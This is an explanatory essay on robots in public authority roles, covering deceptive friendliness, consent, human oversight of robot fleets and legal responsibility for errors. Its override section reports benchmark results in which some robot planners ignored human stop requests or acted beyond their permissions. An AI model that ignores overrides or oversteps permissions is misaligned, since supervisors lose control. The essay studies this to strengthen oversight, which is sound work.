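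The email example is good evidence that people can come to depend on a technology without deciding to, but it does little to support the case for charisma, because few people admire their email. Gladden's examples of devotion to robots come mostly from fiction, such as *Metropolis*, in which the robot Maria leads workers into a disastrous revolt. He accepts that people who obey a traffic light or a recorded voice on the underground are obeying the people behind it.

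Experiments only modestly support his theory. Pepper's success as a friendly equal in Toronto suggests some referent power, but people can take a robot's advice on a memory test without being devoted to it.

UBTech's U1 is closer to what Gladden had in mind. At its launch in June 2026, a company executive promised that the robot "will love you unconditionally", and The Straits Times' *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, ‘always loyal’ humanoid robots* reports more than 13,300 advance orders. The robot chats, reminds people to take their medicine and offers soothing words when it detects stress. UBTech is selling a robot that is devoted to its owner, whereas a charismatic leader needs followers who are devoted to the leader. Still, a lonely man who has grown fond of his U1 may start to take its advice on money as well as medicine. The company that controls the software would then have influence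 over him that no employer, agency or law had granted and that would be hard to take away.

### Is a friendly manner deceptive?

UBTech's promise of love is an obvious target for critics who think that friendly robots deceive people. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reviews this dispute. Writing about care for the elderly, Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that people want others to care about them, and that a robot, which cannot care, can satisfy this wish only by giving someone a false belief. They also hold that people have a moral duty to see the world accurately, so even a pleasant delusion is bad. Noel and Amanda Sharkey add that an old person who treats a robotic baby as a living one loses some dignity.

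Other philosophers reply that we do not ask human professionals to feel what they show. A good nurse is gentle with a patient he dislikes, and nobody calls him a fraud. A related view, ethical behaviourism, is that we should judge robots entirely by what they do, since we cannot look inside other people's minds either.

A human-like manner can also help people understand a machine. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a robot that hesitates before clearing a plate from a restaurant table, so that the diner has time to react. The diner learns what the robot is about to do without having to believe that it is shy.

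The defenders have the better case on ordinary politeness. A border officer who says "good morning" without meaning it does not wrong the traveller, and neither does a robot. The critics' case is stronger when a robot's manner leads people to act on a mistaken belief.

The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes two ways a robot can mislead people about itself. It can suggest an ability it lacks, as when a robot has painted eyes but cannot see. Or it can hide an ability it has, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming through a camera in the side of its head. Danaher thinks hiding an ability is much worse because people let their guard down, and he calls it betrayal.

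A robot in authority has many chances to betray people in this way. Suppose the robot in a benefits office asks a claimant how her week has been, and she mentions two days' work for her cousin. If the robot adds this to her file, it has used a friendly question to interrogate her. A stern robot that visibly took notes would have been more honest, because she would have known it was recording her answers.

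Berzuk and colleagues argue that Danaher is too relaxed about robots that merely seem more capable than they are, since people may trust them too much. The volunteers who followed a lost robot through smoke are a good example. A robot can also steer people without saying anything false. In one field experiment, passers-by helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background, presumably without knowing that it was doing so.

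### Does informed consent solve the problem?

One possible answer is to tell people what the robot is and let them choose whether to deal with it. Some laws require operators to disclose that people are talking to a machine. Informed consent requires more than disclosure. In medicine, where the idea is best developed, a patient must understand the treatment as well as agree to it. Someone who signs a form for "tissue removal" has not really consented if she doesn't realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

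Berzuk and colleagues doubt that informing people is enough with social robots. People respond to faces and lifelike movement partly by instinct, so they may know that a robot feels nothing and still react as if it did. As evidence, they cite the volunteers who kept renaming files for a robot even though they knew they could leave.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because even more volunteers stayed for the human experimenter, who had no lifelike disguise to see through. The switching-off experiment also counts against the idea that people are helpless, since 30 of the 43 people who heard the robot beg tried to switch it off anyway. Knowing that it was a machine may have been enough for them, though not for everyone.

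The main difficulty with a robot in authority is that consent means little if a person cannot refuse. Berzuk and colleagues discuss contracts that customers must accept as written if they want the product. A benefits claimant is in a worse position because she can't take her claim elsewhere, and a cyclist at a junction in Hangzhou is never asked to consent. If Gladden is right that obedience grows slowly, consent on the first day would not cover how much someone defers to the robot a year later.

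The companies that build these robots and the agencies that use them must therefore be mainly responsible for preventing manipulation. Berzuk and colleagues compare this responsibility to the legal duty of bars in Canada to look after drunk customers, which bars have because they profit from selling something that weakens people's judgement. They propose that designers match a robot's appearance as closely as possible to its real abilities, and avoid features that take decisions away from people. They admit that a social robot will always mislead people to some extent.

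An agency could also give people a real choice by putting a human clerk or a plain touchscreen next to the robot, with the same rules and the same waiting time. This would work well for a robot that gives out information or checks forms, but not for one that directs traffic, because drivers can't each choose which signal to follow.

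## Can human supervisors keep control of the robots?

Supervisors can keep control of a few robots doing simple jobs if they have a working stop button and time to check the robots' decisions. Keeping control gets harder as each person supervises more robots, and people are bad at catching mistakes by a machine that is usually right.

Human oversight means named people can understand what a system is doing, correct it, overrule it and stop it. A robot's autonomy partly determines how much of their attention it needs, and engineers have tried to measure autonomy since the 1970s.

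### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer comes from underwater robotics. Operators on the surface had trouble steering machines on the seabed because the water was murky and signals arrived late, so engineers wanted computers to take over some of the work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide the decisions. The table shortens their list, uses later researchers' wording, and adds a traffic robot as an example.

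| Level | What the computer does | When a rider has no helmet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An officer watches the road and speaks to the rider |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A screen shows everything the officer could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen offers "warn" or "ignore" |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen recommends a warning |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot speaks once the officer presses "yes" |
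| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The robot speaks after three seconds unless the officer presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The robot speaks, then shows the officer a video clip |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | The officer can look up the clip |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to tell the person | The software selects which clips the officer sees |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The robot speaks, reports nothing and takes no instructions |

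Hangzhou's T2 gives its reminders at level 7 or higher, because it speaks without asking anyone. The police monitor the robots from a central platform, but it is unclear whether every warning appears on their screens.

Automation and human control aren't necessarily opposites, although the list makes them look that way. A robot can operate by itself all day and still have a stop button that works at once. Another robot might need an operator for every movement, but over a connection too slow for her to prevent a collision.

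Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a scale designed for robots in 2014. It runs from manual control to full autonomy in ten steps and records who does the sensing, planning and acting at each step. It also distinguishes robots that request help from robots whose supervisor has to step in without being asked.

This difference matters a lot for supervision. A robot stuck behind a parked van can detect that it isn't moving and call someone, but if it mistakes a brown helmet for hair, nothing prompts a call because its software registers an ordinary offence.

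### The four functions of a traffic robot

A single number for autonomy also hides differences between the parts of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it.

| Function | Helmet reminder | Penalty after three ignored reminders |
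|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The robot's cameras and radar | The same cameras and radar |
| Analyse it | Software detects a missing helmet | Software first, then an officer who can watch the video |
| Decide | Software, using rules that people wrote | A police officer |
| Act | The robot speaks | The police impose the penalty |

The T2 is therefore almost fully automated when it reminds a rider to wear a helmet, but only half automated when a rider is penalized, because an officer reviews the file. However, she sees only the riders the software picked out, and only from the angle at which the robot recorded them. She can reject a file about an innocent rider, but she can't notice an offender the software missed. If the software misses most offenders in one lane and few in another, enforcement could be unfair even if every file she approves is correct.

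Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest judging a proposed level of automation first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and what happens when it is wrong. An automatic helmet reminder does well on these tests because a mistake only briefly annoys a rider. An automatic fine does much worse, at least until someone has established how often the software is wrong.

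*Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out that a robot needs more autonomy for social conversation than for mechanical tasks, since it has to notice and respond to people by itself. A supervisor who approves each fine before it goes out can't do the same for each sentence of a conversation. Giving a robot a chatty persona therefore means that a supervisor can't approve some of what it does in advance, even if its official powers stay the same.

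### Approval, veto and review

A supervisor can approve each of a robot's actions in advance, watch the robot and veto actions she disagrees with, or review its actions afterwards, and these arrangements fail in different ways.

A robot that a supervisor can only veto goes ahead when she is busy or away, whereas one that needs her approval does nothing. A veto therefore protects people only while someone is paying attention. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether she considered and accepted an action or never saw it.

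Approval is the safest of the three, but it can be too slow. Suppose an officer needs 15 seconds to watch a clip and decide. A cyclist riding at 15 kilometres an hour covers about 60 metres in that time, and would be gone before the robot could give its warning.

If the officer had three seconds to veto each warning, the warning would still reach the cyclist in time, but the officer probably couldn't keep up. Hangzhou's 15 robots together gave a warning about every seven seconds in early May. If warnings arrived at random, about a third would come within three seconds of the one before, and the officer would have to judge two at once. Overlaps would be more common in practice, because riders bunch together when the light turns red.

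That leaves review afterwards, which is good enough for reminders. Nobody can take back a mistaken reminder, but it does little harm, and the police can use the mistake to improve the software. Approval beforehand suits fines, since a fine can wait a day.

Human supervision is harder when a robot can block a doorway. Reviewing its decision afterward would be too late for someone it trapped during a fire, and waiting for a supervisor's approval might let someone dangerous in. The designer could let the robot block the door without approval but give everyone nearby a way to make it move, like the push bar on an emergency exit.

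### How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is roboticists' term for the number of robots one person can handle. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed estimating it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the supervisor must then spend on the robot.

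**robots per supervisor = 1 + neglect time / interaction time**

If a robot can run unattended for nine minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help (its interaction time), a supervisor can handle 1 + 9/1 = 10 robots. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises the number to 19, and so does halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. A robot under constant teleoperation has a neglect time close to zero, so each one needs its own operator.

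The formula overestimates how many robots a supervisor can manage if the interaction time comes from tests with a single robot. Olsen and Goodrich warn that each robot requires more effort as the supervisor takes on more of them, because she has to remember what each one is doing. If supervising ten robots doubles the interaction time to two minutes, the formula gives 1 + 9/2, or five and a half robots, so she is supervising almost twice as many as she can manage.

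Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* that the supervisor spends the extra time choosing which robot to attend to next, recalling its situation, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of the work when there were many robots, so a better joystick would not help much.

They also found that people step in sooner than they need to. Users in their simulations redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short tasks because they did not trust it with longer ones. Neglect times measured without a user therefore overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. In their search tasks, adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).

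Later estimates are similar. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve robots. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds. About half of these interruptions were take-offs, which took the pilot five seconds, and the others took between 38 and 51 seconds. Those times imply a limit of roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot.

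A supervisor can get around the limit by sending the same command to many robots at once, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found some tasks in which performance never levelled off. In an emergency, she could stop 200 traffic robots with one command, but this method would not help her decide whether 200 riders had broken the law.

Averages can also make supervision look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often one laboratory robot needed help while learning four tasks, and estimated from this that ten such robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. At the higher figure, if each robot needs help at random times, about a quarter of the calls would come while the operator was already helping another robot. Such a delay may be acceptable when a robot is learning to handle test tubes, but someone whom a robot has wrongly stopped from entering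 a clinic would have to wait outside until the operator was free.

### Reviewing Hangzhou's warnings

The Hangzhou robots drive themselves, so most of a supervisor's work would probably be checking whether the riders they warned had done anything wrong.

In early May, each robot gave a warning every 103 seconds on average, so the 15 robots together gave one about every seven seconds. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds checking each warning could keep up with just under seven robots, so the city would need just over two reviewers working full-time. SUPCON expected to have almost 200 robots by the end of the year. At the same rate, 200 robots would need about 29 reviewers.

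At August's rate of about 100 warnings per robot per day, there would be less to check.

| Warnings per robot | Reviewers for 15 robots | Reviewers for 200 robots |
|---|---|---|
| One every 103 seconds | 2.2 | 29 |
| 100 a day | 0.8 | 11 |

These figures assume that robots and reviewers both work seven and a half hours a day and that the reviewers never take a break or fall behind. A real review centre would need more people, especially to keep up during rush hour. But even 29 reviewers is far fewer than the 200 officers needed to put one at every junction, so the police could not easily claim that checking every warning was impossible.

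Whether a review centre would be worth the money depends on what follows a warning. If 5% of the 170,000 warnings were wrong, the 8,500 mistaken reminders would hardly justify one. If every warning had been a fine, 8,500 innocent people would have had to pay or appeal.

Checking all 170,000 warnings at 15 seconds each would take about 710 hours. If an appeal took an official 20 minutes, 2,125 appeals would take just as long. So if more than a quarter of the people wrongly fined appealed, the police would save time by checking every case first, provided that the reviewers caught the mistakes.

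Protecting riders from wrongful penalties does not require a person to review every warning, because the police receive a file only after three ignored reminders. If there were one file for every 50 warnings, the 15 robots would have produced about 80 files a day at the May rate. An officer who spent two minutes on each would finish in under three hours, so careful human approval of every penalty would be practical.

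### Why reviewers miss mistakes

An officer who watches 240 clips an hour will not catch every mistake. If 5% of the warnings are wrong, she has to find 12 mistakes among 228 correct warnings. Suppose she catches eight of the 12. At that rate, she would miss about 2,800 of the 8,500 mistakes in 170,000 warnings.

Better software would make fewer mistakes, but each one could be harder to catch. If a supervisor reviewed about 200 warnings an hour and only one in 200 were wrong, she would see about one mistake an hour and spend the rest of the time agreeing with the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to research showing that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described automation creating jobs in which operators had a great deal of responsibility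 and very little to do.

Employers can make this worse by setting speed targets. If a review centre sets a target of 240 clips an hour, an officer who replays an unclear clip falls behind, while a colleague who approves everything looks efficient.

Explanations from the software do not reliably help supervisors. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing job candidates in which explaining the AI's advice did not reduce the harm done by wrong advice. They also worry that people lose the skills they need to supervise a machine once it does the work for them. For example, an officer who has spent ten years at junctions knows how a rider behaves just before crossing on red, but a replacement who has seen junctions only on a screen may not.

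Supervisors can also introduce their own mistakes. An officer might reject a correct file because the rider looks respectable, or approve a doubtful one because the rider doesn't. The final decisions could then be less fair than the software's, even though a human checked them all.

Ben Green studied policies that require people to oversee government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He concluded that people often cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues cite him when they warn that simply having a supervisor can create an illusion of control.

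Green's conclusion is a strong reason against buying bad software and relying on officials to correct it, but a weaker reason to remove the officials. A reviewer who catches eight of 12 mistakes still spares eight people a wrongful fine. The danger is that a city would treat her as if she caught all 12, and she may also be blamed for the four she missed.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation, in which a person keeps doing part of the task, as a way to keep them involved and aware of what is happening. In a review centre, the officer could watch each clip and write down what she saw before seeing the software's verdict. The centre could also mix in clips with verdicts it knew to be wrong, perhaps five an hour, and count how many she caught. This would keep her looking for mistakes and let the city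 measure how good its oversight was.

### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues' framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. In this framework, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

They list five conditions for this, three of which concern whether the supervisor can tell that something is wrong. She needs the right information, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. At a traffic review centre, she would need to see the seconds before the alleged offence as well as a still picture of it, because a rider may have crossed the line to let an ambulance past. If the screen shows 16 clips at once, she may fail to notice the ambulance. Even if she notices it, she needs a clear standard for when it excuses the rider.

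The other two conditions are that she has the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and that some intervention would work in the time available. A junior officer may have permission to reject a file but believe that her sergeant will complain if she does it often. A supervisor with a stop button may know that pressing it would leave a 98-kilogram robot standing in a cycle lane.

Watching individual decisions is only one layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least two more, one for people who look for patterns and can redesign the system, and one for people who enforce laws and contracts. An officer reviewing single clips might see a few odd mistakes on a wet day, while an engineer with a month of data could find that errors triple in heavy rain. Somebody then needs the power to keep the robots indoors in that weather, even when the company would prefer to collect more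 data.

Adding supervisors does not always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would feel responsible enough to act. They therefore recommend writing down who watches what, who decides and when.

Attackers may also target the oversight system. If a supervisor can redirect 200 robots from her desk, someone who steals her password can too. An emergency stop should be easy for many people to use, but a command that sends robots somewhere or gives them new powers should need more than one person's approval.

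### Will a robot obey an override?

AI models do not always follow instructions to change their behavior or shut down, so a robot's stop button should work regardless of what the model does. The simplest design cuts power to the motors through a separate circuit. But supervisors also need to make smaller corrections, such as telling a robot to leave a rider alone, and those instructions usually have to pass through the robot's software.

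In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to test whether human supervisors can keep control of a robot. They argue that most robot benchmarks measure whether a robot can finish a task, but not whether it stays within its permissions. Their example is a household robot that has to fetch a mug and can't see it on the counter. The robot could look inside a cabinet of fragile objects, but it needs a supervisor's approval to open the cabinet. If it opens the cabinet without approval and finds the mug, it gets full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

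EmbodiedGovBench measures whether a robot uses only permitted abilities, copes with failing sensors, recovers safely from mistakes, follows its rules in new settings, stays within its permissions after an update, responds to human overrides, and leaves a complete record of what it did and who authorised it.

Qin and colleagues tested four planners (programs that choose a robot's next action) in a simulated home. They ran 125 scenarios, and in 25 of them a human told the robot to stop or change what it was doing.

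| Planner | Override requests noticed | Override requests obeyed | Tasks completed, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions it is likely to be able to do | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Cares only about finishing the task | 0% | 0% | 89.6% |
| Writes its own code | 56% | 40% | 88.0% |
| Checks rules before acting | 100% | 100% | 69.6% |

The three planners without rule checks looked almost equally good at household tasks, but one responded to some overrides and the other two responded to none. A city that compared robots only by how many tasks they completed would miss this difference.

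The two planners that scored zero had no way to detect an override request, while the planner with the perfect score had a filter built to handle such requests. The results therefore show that developers have to build in a response to overrides and can't rely on general competence to produce one. They do not show how often robots on sale today ignore their supervisors, because all four planners were simplified stand-ins and the language model behind the tests dates from 2024.

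The scoring is also odd in places. The planners that ignored every override got the best possible mark for speed of response because they recorded no delay. The rule-checking planner completed only 52% of its tasks in the override scenarios, while the others completed 92% to 100%, but some of that gap is presumably because a robot that stops when told to can't finish its task. Qin and colleagues have also designed robot software of the kind that scored best, so other researchers should repeat the test.

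The researchers also found problems when they changed a robot's permissions mid-task. The planner designed only to finish the task detected 40% of the changes and broke the new limits half the time. The rule-checking planner detected every change and never broke the limits, but it often failed to adapt its plan. Traffic robots would need a similar update if the police decided to stop reporting a particular offence. If some robots missed it, they would keep adding the offence to riders' files at their junctions after other robots had stopped.

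Qin and colleagues did not test a fleet, so their results do not show whether a single stop command would reach 200 robots. A city could find out by sending the command monthly at a quiet hour and counting the robots that kept moving.

### Missing safeguards in care systems

Care for older and ill people is one of the few fields where researchers have checked how often developers describe any safeguards. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed papers on 93 AI systems that monitor or assist patients, mostly at home. They looked for safeguards such as human oversight, a way to override the system, or an auditable record, and did not count data protection alone.

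For 24 of the 93 systems, they either found no such safeguard or could not tell from the paper whether there was one. This was most common among systems that only analyse data, raise alerts or make recommendations (20 of 67). It was also true of one of the 14 systems that prepare or trigger an action under human supervision, and of two of the eight that act without immediate human confirmation. Two of eight is worrying for such machines, but eight systems are too few to support a general rate.

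A system that only gives advice may need as much oversight as one that acts on its own, because a nurse can respond only to the alerts she receives. Developers may think it needs less because the nurse makes the decision. But if the software fails to recognise a fall, she gets no alert, and the patient is left on the floor without anyone having made a decision.

Ragusa and colleagues call this a gap in readiness and reporting but do not claim that the safeguards were absent. Some developers may have built a stop button and not thought it worth mentioning, but a hospital choosing between two systems would still have no way of knowing which one had it.

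Of the 93 systems in the review, 16 had a robot body. Nine of these could prepare, trigger or carry out an action rather than only advise, compared with 13 of the 77 without a body. Only four systems had reached sustained everyday use. None of them had a robot body, and all four left the action to people. The review therefore has no evidence on whether carers keep checking a robot's decisions after working with it for a year.

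ElliQ, a companion robot for older people that Ragusa and colleagues discuss separately, has reached the market. It starts conversations and gives reminders on its own, but its makers do not intend it to diagnose or treat anyone. Users can share a weekly report with their doctors, who decide how to respond.

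## Who is responsible when the robot is wrong?

Several people and companies usually share responsibility for a robot's mistake. Which of them has to answer for it depends on whether the victim wants compensation, punishment by a court, or an explanation from the people in charge. New EU rules will soon make some compensation claims easier, but they will help a traveller injured by a robot much more than one sent to the wrong queue.

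### A wrong turn at the border

Suppose a humanoid robot at an airport reads travellers' documents and points each person to a queue. Ana has a valid residence permit in a design the government introduced two months ago. The robot's software mistakes it for an expired permit and sends her to the queue for people with document problems. The officer there assumes the robot had a good reason, and holds her in a side room for three hours while he checks. He finds that the permit is valid, but Ana has missed her €600 connecting flight.

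Besides that officer, five parties were involved. A developer trained the AI model that reads the documents, and another company built the robot. An integrator, a firm that combines parts from different suppliers into a working system, connected the robot to the border agency's records and wrote the rules for assigning queues. The agency put the robot in the hall, and a supervisor was watching it and 11 other robots.

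| Party | What it knew | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model sometimes misreads documents | Training, updates and warnings to customers |
| Robot maker | The camera works badly in glare | The camera, the lighting and a way to call an officer |
| Integrator | Its tests did not include the new permit | The tests and the rules for assigning queues |
| Border agency | The new permits were in use | Whether to use robots, how many staff to employ, and what officers do with a referral |
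| Supervisor | A line on a screen: "permit expired, queue 4" | An override button, for about six seconds |

None of the five foresaw that Ana would miss her flight. But the agency knew about the new permits and the integrator knew which documents it had tested, so one email between them could have prevented the mistake. Both were careless, and it is fair to blame them, even though a sophisticated AI model was involved. The officer also deserves some blame if he treated the robot's referral as proof, since he, not the robot, had the power to detain her.

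### Matthias's responsibility gap

The case is harder if everyone was careful. Suppose the integrator had tested hundreds of the new permits, the software had read them all correctly, and no engineer can work out why it misread Ana's. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that in cases like this it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument has three main premises and a conclusion:

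1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it does, because its behaviour comes partly from examples and experience, not from instructions they wrote.
3. The operator often can't control it either, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
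4. Therefore, learning machines will do some harm for which nobody had enough control to be justly responsible.

Matthias adds that society won't give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work, so the gap will keep growing.

He thinks the operating manual determines who is responsible for an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, which gives the operator control, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that learns.

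One of his examples is a lot like Ana's case. A lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but it could not have predicted that particular wait.

Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning while they work. A border robot's model might stay the same between updates, so the integrator could at least test the version that travellers will meet. This weakens the second premise but does not refute it. As Matthias points out, people can check a neural network only by testing it on examples, and no set of tests covers every permit under every lighting condition.

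The third premise is less convincing at an airport. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and he says nobody would need the program if an expert could check every result. But the airport has plenty of officers who can read a permit. The agency chose to have one person watch 12 robots when it could have paid for more supervisors, although supervisors miss mistakes even when they have time to look.

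### Accepting responsibility in advance

A common reply to Matthias is that somebody always chose to use the machine. The agency's director did not control how the robot read Ana's permit, but he decided to put the robot in the hall, and he can accept responsibility for its mistakes in advance.

Error rates support this reply. Suppose tests show that the robots send one traveller in 10,000 to the wrong queue, and 20,000 people pass through the airport every day. The director can't know that Ana will be sent to the wrong queue, but he can expect two such errors a day, or 730 a year, and prepare for them. For example, he can post an officer at queue 4 who puts people back in the right queue within five minutes.

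Matthias rejects statistics as an answer. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. That is true, but someone who knows roughly how often a machine will harm people and uses it anyway has made a decision about that harm.

In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". He is right. The director is responsible for exposing 20,000 people a day to a known risk, which is not the same as being responsible for misreading one permit. The difference matters a great deal if a prosecutor wants to imprison the director for a mistake that careful tests did not reveal, though it matters little if Ana wants an apology and her money back.

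Before anything goes wrong, the agency also has to settle who will be responsible. If the director who signed the contract has left, his successor can say she inherited the robots, and the minister can say nobody showed him the test results. Ana might then spend months writing to people who each blame someone else.

### Blaming the nearest person

If nobody has accepted responsibility in advance, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, at the expense of a human operator who had little control over it.

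One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot stopped working, and two fairly young pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning the wings lost lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

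The warning system made this harder to see. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning resumed, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so any failure after the handover is officially the pilot's.

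In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal came to a very different conclusion when it convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said that the lower court, which had acquitted both companies in 2023, had not considered the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. Both companies plan to appeal to France's highest court, as dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports. Courts can therefore move blame away from the nearest person, but this case took 17 years, and few people would pursue a claim that long over a missed flight.

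The supervisor at the border was in a similar position to the pilots. Because he had an override button, the agency could truthfully announce that a human was in control the whole time. But he had six seconds, 11 other robots to watch and a screen that showed Ana's permit as expired.

Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents where the operator seemed to have a chance to step in. In a contrasting case from the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' complaints of pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

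Sometimes the operator is at fault. If the screen had shown "permit valid, queue 4" and the supervisor had been reading something unrelated, he would deserve some of the blame. An agency can help investigators tell whether the operator was at fault by recording what was on the supervisor's screen and for how long.

### Making the robot a legal person

Another idea is to make the robot itself responsible. In its non-binding resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament suggested this only for the long run and said that, for now, a human had to be responsible.

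A legal person is anything with its own legal rights and duties. A company is one, which is why it can own a building and a customer can sue it. The Parliament argued for treating some robots similarly because it worried, like Matthias, that as robots become more autonomous, they are less like tools, and the harm they do is harder to trace to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it. If the robot itself owed the money, Ana would not have to work out which of the five parties had failed. She could look up the robot's number in a public register, which the Parliament also suggested, and claim from a fund attached to the robot.

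Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that people would use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. They compared such robots to the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. English courts refused to make the member states pay, because the creditors had made their contracts with the Council.

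Ana could end up like the tin creditors. Suppose each robot has a fund of €50,000, and after a faulty update one of them misdirects 100 people in a morning, at an average cost of €1,500 each. Together they are owed €150,000 but receive only the €50,000 in the fund. The companies that made the robot and the agency that used it owe nothing more, and can register another robot the next day. Courts can make a company's owners pay its debts, but they rarely do. The debt wouldn't deter the robot either, since it has no savings or career to lose.

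The worry was realistic, because another option on the Parliament's own list was to limit the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. But members also insisted that victims should not receive less money just because a machine had caused the harm.

Supporters of electronic persons could answer that the law should require a much larger fund, or full insurance. That would protect Ana, but only because of the insurance, which the manufacturer or the agency could buy without making the robot a person. Idaho already has a law that denies personhood to AI, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024.

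### Suing the manufacturer

The EU has instead made it easier to claim from the companies behind the machine. Its revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, including AI systems. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, since a *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although Jones Day warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones.

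A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland explains in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Liability therefore does not depend on Matthias's first premise, because a company can owe money for harm it did not control.

Three of the five parties in Ana's case could be liable. The robot maker is a manufacturer in the ordinary sense, and the new rules also treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The integrator could be liable as the maker of the finished system. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* notes that a firm that substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer. An agency that only uses the robot is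 not normally a manufacturer, and neither is its supervisor.

The rules also help people who can't examine how the robot works. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, such as the robot's records. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company can show otherwise, according to *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026).

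Manufacturers can still avoid liability under the development risks defence if they show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that countries may depart from this defence only under tight conditions. A fault that no test could have revealed is close to the case that worried Matthias, so his responsibility gap may remain for some victims.

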